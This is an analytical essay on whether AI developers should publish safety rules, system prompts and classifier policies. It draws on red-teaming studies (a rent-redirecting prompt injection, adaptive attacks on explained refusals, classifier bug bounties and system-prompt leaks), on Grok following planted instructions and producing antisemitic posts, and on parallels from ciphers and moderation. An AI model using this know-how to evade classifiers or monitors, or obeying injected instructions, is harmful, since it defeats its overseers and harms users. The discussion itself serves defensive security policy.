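Explaining a refusal reveals part of a rule when an attacker can use it. Man, Shang and colleagues (*FORK*, 2026) measured this effect in work for AWS, Amazon's cloud business. They studied a classifier that checks each action an AI agent proposes. In one example, a user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment after reading the landlord's notices, but an attacker has planted an instruction in one of them to send the rent to a different account.

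The researchers compared a classifier that always gave the same uninformative refusal with one that explained each refusal. An AI attacker read every message and adapted. It had five attempts at each of 474 tasks and succeeded at a task if any attempt worked. It succeeded on 30.3% of tasks against the classifier that gave no explanation and 39.3% against the one that did. With that many tasks, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

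Some of the increase may have come from a change in what the classifier blocks when it is asked to explain itself, since it makes its decision and writes its message in a single step. On a second set of tasks, where the attacks were fixed in advance and the attacker read nothing, the attack success rate still rose from 1.2% to 2.7% when the classifier gave explanations.

Better explanations removed most of the increase in successful attacks. Man and colleagues had the classifier develop written guidance by practising against an attacker that read its messages. The attacker's success rate then fell to 31.1%, almost as low as when refusals came without explanations. The guidance also improved the classifier's decisions, but another of their tests isolated the effect of the wording by keeping the guidance on decisions the same. The attacker succeeded on 22.6% of tasks when the refusals were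 uninformative and 22.1% when they were carefully worded, while the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed under attack rose from 60.1% to 86.1%.

Whether an explanation helped the attacker depended on its content. In the rent example, a poor explanation is that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, so the attacker forges a second record. A better one is that the user asked to change the amount and not the recipient, which gives the attacker no condition to fake. Companies could use the same distinction to decide what to publish, since a rule that depends on something the attacker can't forge is safer to publish than one that depends on a claim.

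Man and colleagues produced the guidance in a single training run, and all their results concern feedback during an attack. An attacker can learn more in advance from a published policy, but can't learn from it which part of the policy stopped a particular attempt.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic has tested its classifiers on people who knew something about how they worked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, which Anthropic trained using written rules about which weapons content to permit and which to block. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. It told them how the system was built, gave them ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

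The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports.

This shows that a safeguard can hold up for thousands of hours against people who know its general design. But Anthropic gave everyone the same description, so there was no uninformed group to show how much that knowledge helped. The description also covered only the architecture, which reveals much less than the classifiers' full rules would. And this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to sell.

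Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, whose refusal rate on ordinary traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the model without classifiers. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Their paper includes an example of the written rules, but they said they "omit certain details to preserve system security". Anthropic therefore seems to have considered the broad categories of forbidden content safe enough to publish, at least in a research paper.

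Later tests compared different designs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Queries from testers | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
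| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

Testers found four flaws in the oldest design that worked on all eight questions, taking 27 hours on average to find them. The second design had one such flaw, which took 100 hours to find. In the third, no tester in the paid programme got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The newest design adds a check on the model's internal activity. Testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours, and the design flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

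Anthropic appears to have halved the rate of serious flaws by letting the classifier read questions and answers together, which doesn't require secrecy. But two flaws are too few to rule out luck as the cause of the improvement. The experts' success against the third design also shows that better-equipped attackers can find flaws that paid testers miss in hundreds of hours of trying, so the newest design may have such flaws too.

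### Government testers with inside information

Government testers have had much more information than Anthropic's paid volunteers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, details of the safeguards' architecture, a record of known weaknesses, and the detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked and practise on models with no safeguards.

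These testers found several universal jailbreaks. One was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. The company says its documents helped the teams "target high-value testing areas rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* likewise credits non-public tools and safeguard details from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Institute also used privileged access to find more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

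This is the strongest sign from developers themselves that detailed knowledge helps skilled attackers. But the testers received many kinds of help, and publishing an instruction set would give readers only the content policy and perhaps the architecture. They wouldn't get an unprotected model to practise on, or live scores that let an attacker see after every attempt whether the last change helped. No equally skilled team worked without the documents, so nobody can say how many of the flaws the testers would have found anyway.

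Leaked prompts have also reportedly led to further attacks. Yang and colleagues cite one case involving a coding agent and another involving an email assistant. The coding agent also had a poorly protected tool that attackers could use to obtain sensitive files. The leaked prompt may have helped them find the tool, but hiding the prompt again would not have made the tool more secure.

### What openly released models show

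Anyone who downloads an openly released model can read, rewrite or delete its system prompt, so hiding the prompt can't protect the model from the person running it. Researchers can use these models to see how much an attack depends on the prompt.

A jailbreak's success sometimes depends heavily on the system prompt. *Is the System Message Really Important to Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) tested jailbreaks prepared for models without a system prompt. On a small version of Meta's Llama 2, they worked every time without a system prompt but only 7% of the time with a long one. The paper also reports that some jailbreaks carried over from one prompt to another, and that the prompt made much less difference on the Vicuna models.

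The Llama result gives some support to the argument about rehearsal. An attacker who had practised on a copy without the right prompt would usually have failed against the real service. But the long prompt may have made the model harder to attack, even for someone who had read it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to prepare some attacks with the long prompt and some without it, then try both on the model that uses it. If both kinds failed equally often, the company could publish the prompt without losing the protection it provides.

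### Attacks that succeed without the instructions

Some attacks work on systems with very different instructions. In July 2026, the security company Mindgard reported that a simple jailbreak that had produced sexual and violent images in ChatGPT also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the same prompt, though Mindgard says repeated attempts can eventually succeed. xAI publishes prompts for its Grok assistant and OpenAI publishes none for ChatGPT, so having a published prompt can't explain why the jailbreak worked on both.

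In the IBM tests, a simulated customer who used no tactics and just kept asking for something the airline's policy forbade succeeded in 42.5% of runs. This customer hadn't read the policy, so reading it could hardly have been essential to getting the agent to break it.

Man and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker's ability to adapt can matter more than any of the knowledge tested so far. Fixed attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no classifier in place, succeeded 0.1% to 0.2% of the time. An attacker that had no access to private rules, but watched what happened and adjusted its approach, succeeded on 66% to 74% of tasks. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the adaptive attacker had five tries at each task and could alter the user's messages as well as the documents the agent read.

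Theory also suggests that some attacks don't depend on knowing the rules. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* describes a mathematical argument that a filter with less computing power than the model it protects will always have gaps. The gaps come from the difference in computing power, so they would exist whether or not the company published the filter's rules. The argument doesn't establish how hard they are to find in practice.

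Attackers can succeed without the instructions, but knowing them might still make attacks succeed more often. In the IBM study, the attacker that studied the policy did better than the one that didn't, though both often succeeded. That kind of difference is enough to support the security objection. It matters less for a system that is already easy to attack, because most attackers would get through even if the instructions were secret.

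### Published test prompts

The Aithos Foundation has studied whether publication can weaken models in another way. In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, Libert and Henselmans (2026) compared models' responses to a widely circulated test prompt with their responses to rewordings of it. The prompt is a forbidden request that researchers use to check whether models refuse. Llama 3.3 failed to refuse the exact published prompt about 85% of the time and Qwen 3 about 30%, although both refused most of the rewordings. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version.

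Libert and Henselmans conclude that published prompts get into training data and create narrow blind spots. Their results show that failures cluster around the published wording, but not that publication caused them. Researchers may have adopted the prompt because its wording was unusually effective at making models fail, in which case the models might have failed on it even if nobody had published it.

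One check would be to test similar prompts that had always been private and see whether failures cluster around their original wording too. Another would be to search the models' training data for the published prompt. The study's summary mentions neither check. The most convincing test would be to train two copies of a small model on data that differs only in whether it includes the prompt.

Libert and Henselmans's finding, if correct, applies to test prompts rather than rules. Copies of a test prompt online may include answers that comply with it, whereas a rule is an instruction to refuse. The study is therefore a reason to keep some test questions private, but not to hide the rules.

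### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether knowing the instructions helps attackers by randomly dividing them into two groups and giving only one group the instructions. Both groups would attack the same model, with the same forbidden questions, time limit and prize money. Random assignment matters because people who seek out published prompts may also be better attackers. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) compared four groups of human participants and concluded that prior knowledge affected how well their jailbreaks worked.

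A study would need a separate group of attackers for each layer of the instructions, because a model spec might not help attackers at all while a detailed refusal policy helped them a lot. The researchers should record how often attacks succeed, how many hours the first success takes, and how many requests are blocked before it. The success rate alone might not show whether publication saved attackers time if the same number eventually succeeded.

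Some people in the uninformed group might extract the system prompt themselves. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study in which 92.2% of 14,904 custom chatbots were vulnerable to extraction. The researchers should keep anyone who extracts the prompt in the uninformed group, because a company that keeps its prompt secret faces the same leaks. The comparison would then measure what secrecy achieves in practice.

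The number of attempts needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time without the text and 8% of the time with it. The researchers might want an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard formula then gives the number of attempts in each group, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to those two chances:

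*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

This assumes that every attempt is independent, which would be true if each came from a different person. Attempts by one person tend to succeed or fail together, because skill and method carry over. To allow for this, researchers multiply the total by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten attempts each and a *ρ* of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group would then need about 2,005 attempts from roughly 200 people. The two groups together would be more than twice as large as the active group in Anthropic's first test.

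AI attackers would be cheaper than human ones, but a thousand attempts by one model would vary about as little as a thousand attempts by one person. The researchers would need many different methods and many different models that don't refuse to take part.

A trial of this size could still miss a small effect. Distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 6% one would take about 8,150 independent attempts in each group. If the smaller trial found no clear difference, a company could reasonably rule out a very large benefit to attackers from publication, but not a smaller one.

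The best-defended systems are even harder to study this way because serious failures are rare. Testers found 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's older classifiers. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 1.26 million queries in each group by the same formula, even if every query were independent. In practice, researchers would have to count smaller successes, such as getting a single answer past the classifier, and assume that text that helps with one answer also helps with all eight.

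## What happened when other fields hid or published their rules

Because there is so little experimental evidence, both sides draw on the history of other fields. Advocates of openness cite locks and ciphers whose makers relied on secrecy until somebody broke the designs. Defenders of secrecy cite spam filters and tax audits, where organisations still hide how they decide what to block or whom to check.

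### Locks, DVDs and travel cards

During the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened two of Britain's most trusted locks. The first was Chubb's detector lock, patented in 1818, which jammed if a thief lifted one of its levers too far, and so warned the owner. Hobbs opened it in about 25 minutes. The second was made by the Bramah company, which had displayed it in its shop window for around sixty years and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Hobbs picked it in 51 hours spread over 16 days and won the prize.

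Both makers had patented their designs, so the mechanisms weren't secret, but the trade preferred not to discuss how to defeat them. Some people worried that Hobbs was teaching burglars. He replied that criminals "know already much more than we can teach them". Lockmakers then improved their products. Hobbs was not a neutral critic, since he had come to London to sell a rival American lock. Few burglars would also have had 16 days to work on a lock undisturbed, as he did.

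The same dispute arose in 2003, when the researcher Matt Blaze published a paper showing how someone with the key to one office could make a master key for the whole building. According to Schneier (2003), locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century but nobody had discussed it in public, and the locksmiths were furious about the paper. Their silence had mainly kept the information from people choosing locks.

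The film industry's secret cipher for DVDs, the Content Scramble System, stayed secret for about three years. Manufacturers could see it only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. In October 1999 a group that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released a program that decrypted the discs. A poorly protected key in one company's software player had helped expose the system. Cryptographers soon found that the cipher was weak even for its short 40-bit key. The industry sued people who distributed the program, but it couldn't replace the cipher without making millions of DVD players useless.

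A stronger, published cipher might not have protected the films on DVD either, because every player had to contain a key that unlocked them, and customers had the players at home. The case is good evidence that widely distributed secrets leak, but weaker evidence that publishing the cipher would have helped.

The cipher in the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card chip introduced in 1994, stayed secret for longer. The chip's maker, NXP, did not publish it. London and the Netherlands used the chip for public transport, and many offices used it for door passes. By the end of 2007, researchers had photographed the chip's layers under a microscope and reconstructed part of the cipher. In 2008 a team at Radboud University in the Netherlands described the whole system and showed that an attacker could recover a secret key in less than a second, after one or two exchanges with a genuine card reader.

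Customers could already see that the chip's 48-bit keys were short, but secrecy had concealed flaws that let an attacker avoid trying every key. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop the Radboud team from publishing. The court refused, reasoning that any damage would come from selling a flawed chip, not from an article about it. NXP released a replacement that used a public cipher, but operators then had to replace their cards and readers.

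### The police radio ciphers

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use in more than 120 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published most of the standard but kept its ciphers secret from the 1990s onwards. To see them, manufacturers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and build protection against reverse engineering into their radios. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe extracting three of the four ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio despite these measures. They found five vulnerabilities in TETRA, two of them critical.

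The most embarrassing weakness was in TEA1, the cipher for general commercial use. Its advertised key was 80 bits long, but a hidden step reduced it to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and the researchers could find the right one in less than a minute on a standard laptop. If trying every 32-bit key takes a minute, trying every 80-bit key at the same speed would take over 500 million years.

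One of TEA1's developers told the online Crypto Museum that the cipher needed this reduction to get export approval, and that it was clearly visible in the code. But the pipeline and railway operators who bought the radios didn't have access to the code, so they couldn't see the weakness.

In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Zetter asked Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, why nobody had told customers. He answered that the ciphers were private and available only under a non-disclosure agreement. He also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, since computing power had doubled every 18 months. But at that rate, a task that takes a minute in 2023 would have taken about ten weeks on one comparable machine in 1998, and a government with a hundred such machines could have finished it in under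 a day.

Meijer and colleagues point out that ETSI's conditions hindered academics more than spies, because spies are willing to steal a specification. They add that researchers could have found one of the most serious flaws without seeing the ciphers, and they suspect that the secrecy discouraged people from looking.

Murgatroyd also pointed out that, apart from the weakness in TEA1, the flaws were in the public part of the standard, which is awkward for advocates of openness. Publication had not been enough to get them fixed, because for two decades either nobody capable of finding them had looked or those who found them had not told ETSI.

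ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor" and said it knew of no attacks on working networks. This is weak evidence that none took place, since someone who records radio signals and decrypts them at home leaves no trace. ETSI made a stronger point when it noted that the researchers had found no weaknesses in TEA2 and TEA3, the ciphers for emergency services. ETSI had kept those secret too, so secrecy doesn't always conceal a bad design.

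ETSI had already written three replacement ciphers and at first planned to keep them secret as well, on the strong recommendation of governments. Customers, security specialists and some of its own members objected. Zetter reports in *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* that about 30 member organisations then agreed to publish all seven ciphers, old and new.

Outside cryptographers have since begun to study the TETRA ciphers. *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025) shows that an 80-bit component of TEA3 splits into two 40-bit parts. It also lists TEA7, one of the replacement ciphers, as obviously weakened. Under ETSI's original plan, only people bound by a non-disclosure agreement could have examined that weakness.

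Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that more flaws became public in August 2025. Some were in end-to-end encryption, which ETSI had recommended as extra protection for users worried about TEA1.

### An open competition

NIST chose the cipher AES through an open competition. In 1997 it invited designers from anywhere in the world to submit ciphers, and in 1998 it accepted fifteen candidates. The designers had good reason to attack each other's work, and rivals found a serious weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry at the first conference. NIST picked five finalists, chose a Belgian design in 2000 and made it a standard in 2001. After 25 years of study, the best published attack on AES in normal use is only slightly faster than trying every key.

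When ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish the TETRA ciphers, it named AES as an example of a public cipher that protects government networks. It said that scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher comes into wide use. The main practical advantage of the AES competition was that weak candidates failed before anyone depended on them. The flaws in TETRA and the MIFARE Classic emerged when millions of devices were already in use.

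AES also had other advantages. Its designers didn't have to weaken it for export, and they could draw on more research than cipher designers had in the early 1990s. The historical record is also biased, because a secret design becomes famous only when someone breaks it. Outsiders can't count a sound design as a success if it has stayed secret.

### Where organisations still keep secrets

Most email services publish a rule against spam, but a filter can't detect directly whether a recipient wanted a message. It infers this from the wording, the sender's record and the number of copies sent, and spammers can disguise some of these signals. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested what happened when spammers added words typical of ordinary email. Without any feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked messages through. When spammers could test messages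 against the filter, adding 30 words had the same effect.

Information about the filter therefore made the attack much easier, though spammers could carry it out without that information. The information came from watching the filter's decisions, which any spammer with an account on the service can do.

The tests used by SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, are public, as is the number of points each adds to a message's score. Spammers can run the filter themselves and rewrite a message until it passes. The filter remains useful partly because each organisation can train it on its own email and change the scores, so a spammer doesn't know exactly what a particular copy will block.

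Banks have a similar problem with stolen cards. If a bank announced that it checked every foreign purchase above £500, thieves would spend £499.

The US tax code is public, but the tax service, the IRS, does not disclose the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. The formula scores each return on how likely an audit is to change the tax due. Since 1981, federal law has allowed the IRS to withhold its selection standards if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. A dishonest taxpayer who had the formula could adjust false deductions until the score looked normal. The IRS also audits some returns at random, which can catch people who have learned to make false returns look normal and helps it update the formula.

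This secrecy has made unfairness harder to detect. In 2023, economists from Stanford University, the US Treasury and elsewhere estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They needed confidential tax data, and because tax returns don't record race, they estimated it from names and addresses. Their confidential access was enough to expose the disparity without revealing the formula to tax cheats. The IRS later acknowledged the disparity and promised changes.

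Google publishes its spam policies and the long manual its human raters use to judge search results, but not the exact weight of each signal in its rankings. Its founders did disclose one signal in 1998, when they described how they ranked pages partly by the links pointing to them. From 2000, a browser toolbar showed people a page's link score out of ten. Website owners began buying and selling links to raise their scores, and Google withdrew the public score in 2016.

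Google would have reason to keep its ranking formula secret even if nobody tried to manipulate the rankings, because rivals could copy it. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats whether disclosure harms security and whether it harms the organisation's competitive position as largely independent questions.

All of these organisations publish their rules but hide their detection signals, which are evidence that someone may be breaking a rule. Publishing a rule can help people find loopholes, but the organisation can close them by changing the rule. If it published its detection signals, people who break the rules could use them to look like people who don't. A taxpayer who follows the published law pays the right tax, but one who only avoids the signals that prompt an audit may still be cheating.

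### Facebook's moderation rules

Content moderation is the closest precedent for AI instructions. Facebook wrote detailed rules about what to allow, and automated systems and thousands of reviewers applied them to billions of users, some of whom were determined to evade the rules.

Until 2018, Facebook published general standards and gave its reviewers much more detailed instructions in private. In May 2017 the Guardian reported on more than 100 leaked manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. In them, Facebook told reviewers, for example, to delete a call to shoot the US president but to leave up many other violent remarks that it didn't consider credible threats. Users could not have worked out such distinctions from the public standards.

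Facebook published its internal enforcement guidelines on 24 April 2018. Monika Bickert, who ran its policy team, said the company did this so that people could see where it drew the line on difficult questions and outside experts could more easily suggest improvements. Facebook also began to let users appeal when it removed individual posts. The leak had already made some of the text public, so the company probably had less to lose by publishing the rest.

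Even then, Facebook withheld the signals its automated systems used to find forbidden posts, some guidance for reviewers, and its list of dangerous people and organisations. It argued that publishing the list would create legal and security risks and help banned groups evade the rules. In January 2021 the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions, asked Facebook to publish the list, or at least examples from it, because users couldn't otherwise know whom they were forbidden to praise. The Intercept published a version with about 4,000 entries that October.

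The list is partly a rule and partly an aid to detection. Users who read it learn whom they may not praise, but an unlisted group that reads it learns that it has escaped notice. A listed group can usually guess its status when its pages disappear, so the secrecy confuses ordinary users more than it keeps that group from knowing it is listed.

No published study appears to have compared evasion before and after Facebook published its rules in April 2018. Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views of content in the third quarter of 2020 were of hate speech, and about three a year later. These figures show no sign that evasion grew beyond Facebook's control once the rules were public. However, they are the company's own and begin more than two years after publication. Facebook's detection also improved during that time, which could have hidden a modest increase in attempts to evade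 it.

Most of the well-known tricks for getting around moderation are meant to avoid detection. In 2021, anti-vaccine groups on Facebook renamed themselves as dance parties. People on TikTok write "unalive" because they believe the word "kill" will trigger the filter. Users of these tricks usually know that a platform restricts the subject, and they guess which words to avoid by noticing which posts disappear.

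Facebook has continued to publish its rules, although it can see far more evidence of evasion than outsiders. This suggests that the company found any resulting evasion tolerable, though withdrawing the rules would also have been embarrassing. The precedent is less reassuring for dangerous technical knowledge, because an AI company can't take back an answer that someone has already copied, whereas Facebook can take down a post that slips through.

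### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to reconcile the computer experts' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the wartime poster slogan "loose lips sink ships." Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, distinguishes four cases by how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

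| | Defenders gain a lot | Defenders gain little |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publication makes little difference |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Information sharing: weigh the two, perhaps telling only trusted people | Military: keep it secret |

In an early draft of *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) argues that how much attackers would gain depends on whether they can attack repeatedly, whether they learn from each attack, and whether they tell each other what they learn. He gives the example of a pit covered by leaves. The pit may stop the first trespasser, but anyone who sees the fall will walk round it next time, and it becomes useless if the survivors post a map on the internet.

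Computers make attacks easy to repeat. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. An attacker with a single copy has a one in twelve chance of picking the safe route. An attacker with twelve copies is certain to find it, after 6.5 tries on average, and can then tell everyone else.

Swire suggests that defenders change their traps unpredictably, so that every attack is like a first attack. If the program moved the safe route at random after each try, an attacker with unlimited copies would need 12 tries on average. For the first attacker, that is less than twice as many as if the route stayed fixed, but the next thousand attackers would also need 12 tries each instead of one.

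Unlike a pit, a hidden camera can go undiscovered even if a trespasser walks past it many times. Swire concludes that the move from physical to computer security weakens the case for hiding firewalls and packaged software, but not the case for hiding surveillance. The same reasoning applies to intrusion detection, the practice of watching a network for signs of an attack.

Defenders' ability to adapt also matters. In Swire's account, disclosure helps them most when many outsiders use a system and nobody can warn the friendly ones privately or order them to fix it. It helps least in an army, which knows who its soldiers are and can give them new orders. The TETRA operators were outside users who had to choose and protect their own radios, and the secrecy kept them from learning that they needed extra protection.

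The model doesn't quantify any of this. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and will make bad decisions if they guess too low. Swire agreed that this is often hard, and said surveillance seemed to be the one clear case for secrecy. Shostack also thought outsiders could hardly tell how well attackers' underground market in information works. A defender may therefore still believe a method is secret after attackers have learned it.

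### Applying the model to AI instructions

Refusal rules are like the pit. An attacker can easily send many requests, see immediately which ones are refused, and post the results on a forum for others to use. The company also can't keep changing what it bans, because a ban has to keep its meaning.

Many people besides attackers need to know these rules, including the businesses that build products on the same models. The AI company has no practical way to tell them all without the text leaking. Refusal rules therefore belong in the top row of Swire's table, as either open source or public domain, depending on how much outsiders can help to improve them.

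Attackers could buy the DVD players, travel cards and police radios that used the failed ciphers and take them apart, but a model such as Claude runs on its company's computers. Secrecy would therefore have a better chance of working for AI safety instructions if attackers couldn't also extract the rules from the model or infer them from its refusals.

Secrecy may still slow down attackers who don't try very hard. Security experts told Swire that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers follow someone else's script without understanding it and give up if one step fails. Swire saw a "practical, albeit limited" benefit in obscurity against these attackers, mostly to gain time until a repair was ready.

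Monitoring triggers belong in the same part of the table as military rules. As with the camera, attackers can't see how close they are to a review, so they have little to post on a forum. Like an army, the company can change a trigger in minutes and tell only its own staff. Outsiders gain little from knowing the exact number, apart from innocent users who want to avoid a review.

Classifiers are harder to categorize because they detect harm but usually block it visibly, so attackers can learn from each block, as the spammers did in Lowd and Meek's experiment. Hiding a classifier's rules therefore only delays attackers. The value of secrecy depends more on how much an attacker can see when a safeguard acts than on whether the company calls it a rule or a signal.

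| | Refusal rules | Classifiers that block openly | Monitoring triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker sees | A refusal, sometimes with a reason | Which wording gets through | Usually nothing until a ban |
| How long a shared discovery stays useful | For years | Until the company retrains the classifier | Until the company changes the limit |
| Value of secrecy | Low | Moderate and temporary | High |

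Acting on information from a secret source, such as a hidden camera, can reveal the source. Swire gives the example of the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. British codebreakers had read it and wanted the Americans to know, but publishing it could have revealed to Germany that its code was broken. So they made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government.

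Video game companies face a small version of this problem. Some wait days or weeks before banning cheaters, then ban many at once, so that the cheaters can't tell how they were detected. An AI company could do the same with people who try to get around minor rules. But it could hardly let someone who might be building a weapon keep full access for several weeks, so in the most serious cases it may have to reveal something about its monitoring each time it acts.

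The owner of a detection signal may be untrustworthy even when there is a strong security case for hiding the signal. Swire warns that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, and he expects the same of companies with monopoly power. In discussing Carnivore, the FBI's system for intercepting email, he writes that security alone probably doesn't justify publishing the code, but that there might be other reasons to publish it. He counts checking whether a system's owner obeys the law as one benefit of openness.

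## What defenders gain from publication, and whether flaws can be repaired

Publishing an AI system's instructions improves security only if someone outside the company finds a fault and the company repairs it. The fault may be in the text, such as an instruction that favours the company's owner, or the model may fail to follow a sound instruction. People can find a bad instruction by reading, but they have to test the model to see whether it follows the published text.

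### What outsiders learned from Grok's prompts

xAI published Grok's system prompt after the "white genocide" incident of May 2025. The excerpt quoted by the AI Futures Project is a template with conditions in it. The line about searching the web appears only if search is on, and the lines about remembering past chats only if memory is on. Someone reading the template could see what Grok might receive, but not which settings applied in a particular conversation.

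Templates can also insert different text for each user. According to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in December 2024 that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Attackers could use these details to plant instructions that took effect only for one person or in one country. A published template would show only placeholders for inserted text, so readers would not see political guidance if a company added it this way.

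On 8 July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison's best guess was that two instructions in the prompt were responsible. One told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and the other told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. A few days later, in a statement posted from Grok's account, xAI blamed different lines, which it had identified by experimenting with the instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human, which led it to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

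If xAI's explanation is correct, a careful reader suspected the wrong instructions because the company's published prompts did not include the line about offending people.

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts began, and users soon found two more faults. When someone asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and answered with that. When someone asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts. xAI's explanation was that the model knew which company had made it and decided to look up what xAI or Musk had said. On that account, there was no instruction for a reader of the prompt to find. Users noticed because the product displayed its searches.

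By 15 July xAI had changed the prompts and posted the changes on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the new lines, xAI told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Outsiders could therefore see the changes and test whether they worked. Potential attackers could also learn about the weakness from the new wording, but the Associated Press had already reported Grok's searches for Musk's views.

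A prompt can't show what a model learned in training. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt change could fully explain the antisemitic posts, because a small change to the prompt wouldn't push other models that far. If Bicking is right, deleting the offending line could leave the underlying tendency in xAI's model in place.

The Grok case is poor evidence on whether publication leads to more attacks, because Grok was already easy to attack. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer showed that if he posted a tweet containing instructions and an invented keyword, Grok would follow the instructions when anyone later used the keyword. Any rise in attacks after May might have had other causes, such as new features or more users. The July failures don't show that publication helped attackers either. xAI traced them to its own instructions and the model's searches, and nobody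 could have studied the line about offending people in the published files.

### Public comment on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI says it has made many changes to its Model Spec because of public feedback since the first version in 2024. The feedback comes from forms, published criticism and organised efforts to gather the public's views. The claim is plausible but hard to assess, because OpenAI doesn't identify those changes when making it. A change log linking each revision to the comment that prompted it would let outsiders judge how much publication had contributed.

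OpenAI lists public feedback as one of four regular sources of changes, along with problems its staff notice, changes in company policy, and new products or abilities. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and dozens of employees have written parts of the text, so the company would probably find many faults without publishing it. Outside readers are most useful for finding faults that employees overlook or have little reason to raise, such as a rule that benefits OpenAI at users' expense.

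Changing the text also doesn't immediately change the model. OpenAI usually writes the spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. A user who persuaded the company to correct a rule might therefore wait months for the model to follow it, and training might not produce the intended result.

Outsiders can check some of this with the test scenarios OpenAI released in March 2026. The company's own results show its models complying better over time, though it acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

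### Whether companies act on reports

Schneier's condition that developers fix faults promptly is harder to meet if researchers can't report them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers had concrete ways to report jailbreaks. To report one involving chemical or biological weapons, a researcher must first be accepted onto a reward programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

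Google instead relies on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but no way to describe a jailbreak method and no acknowledgement that anyone had received the report.

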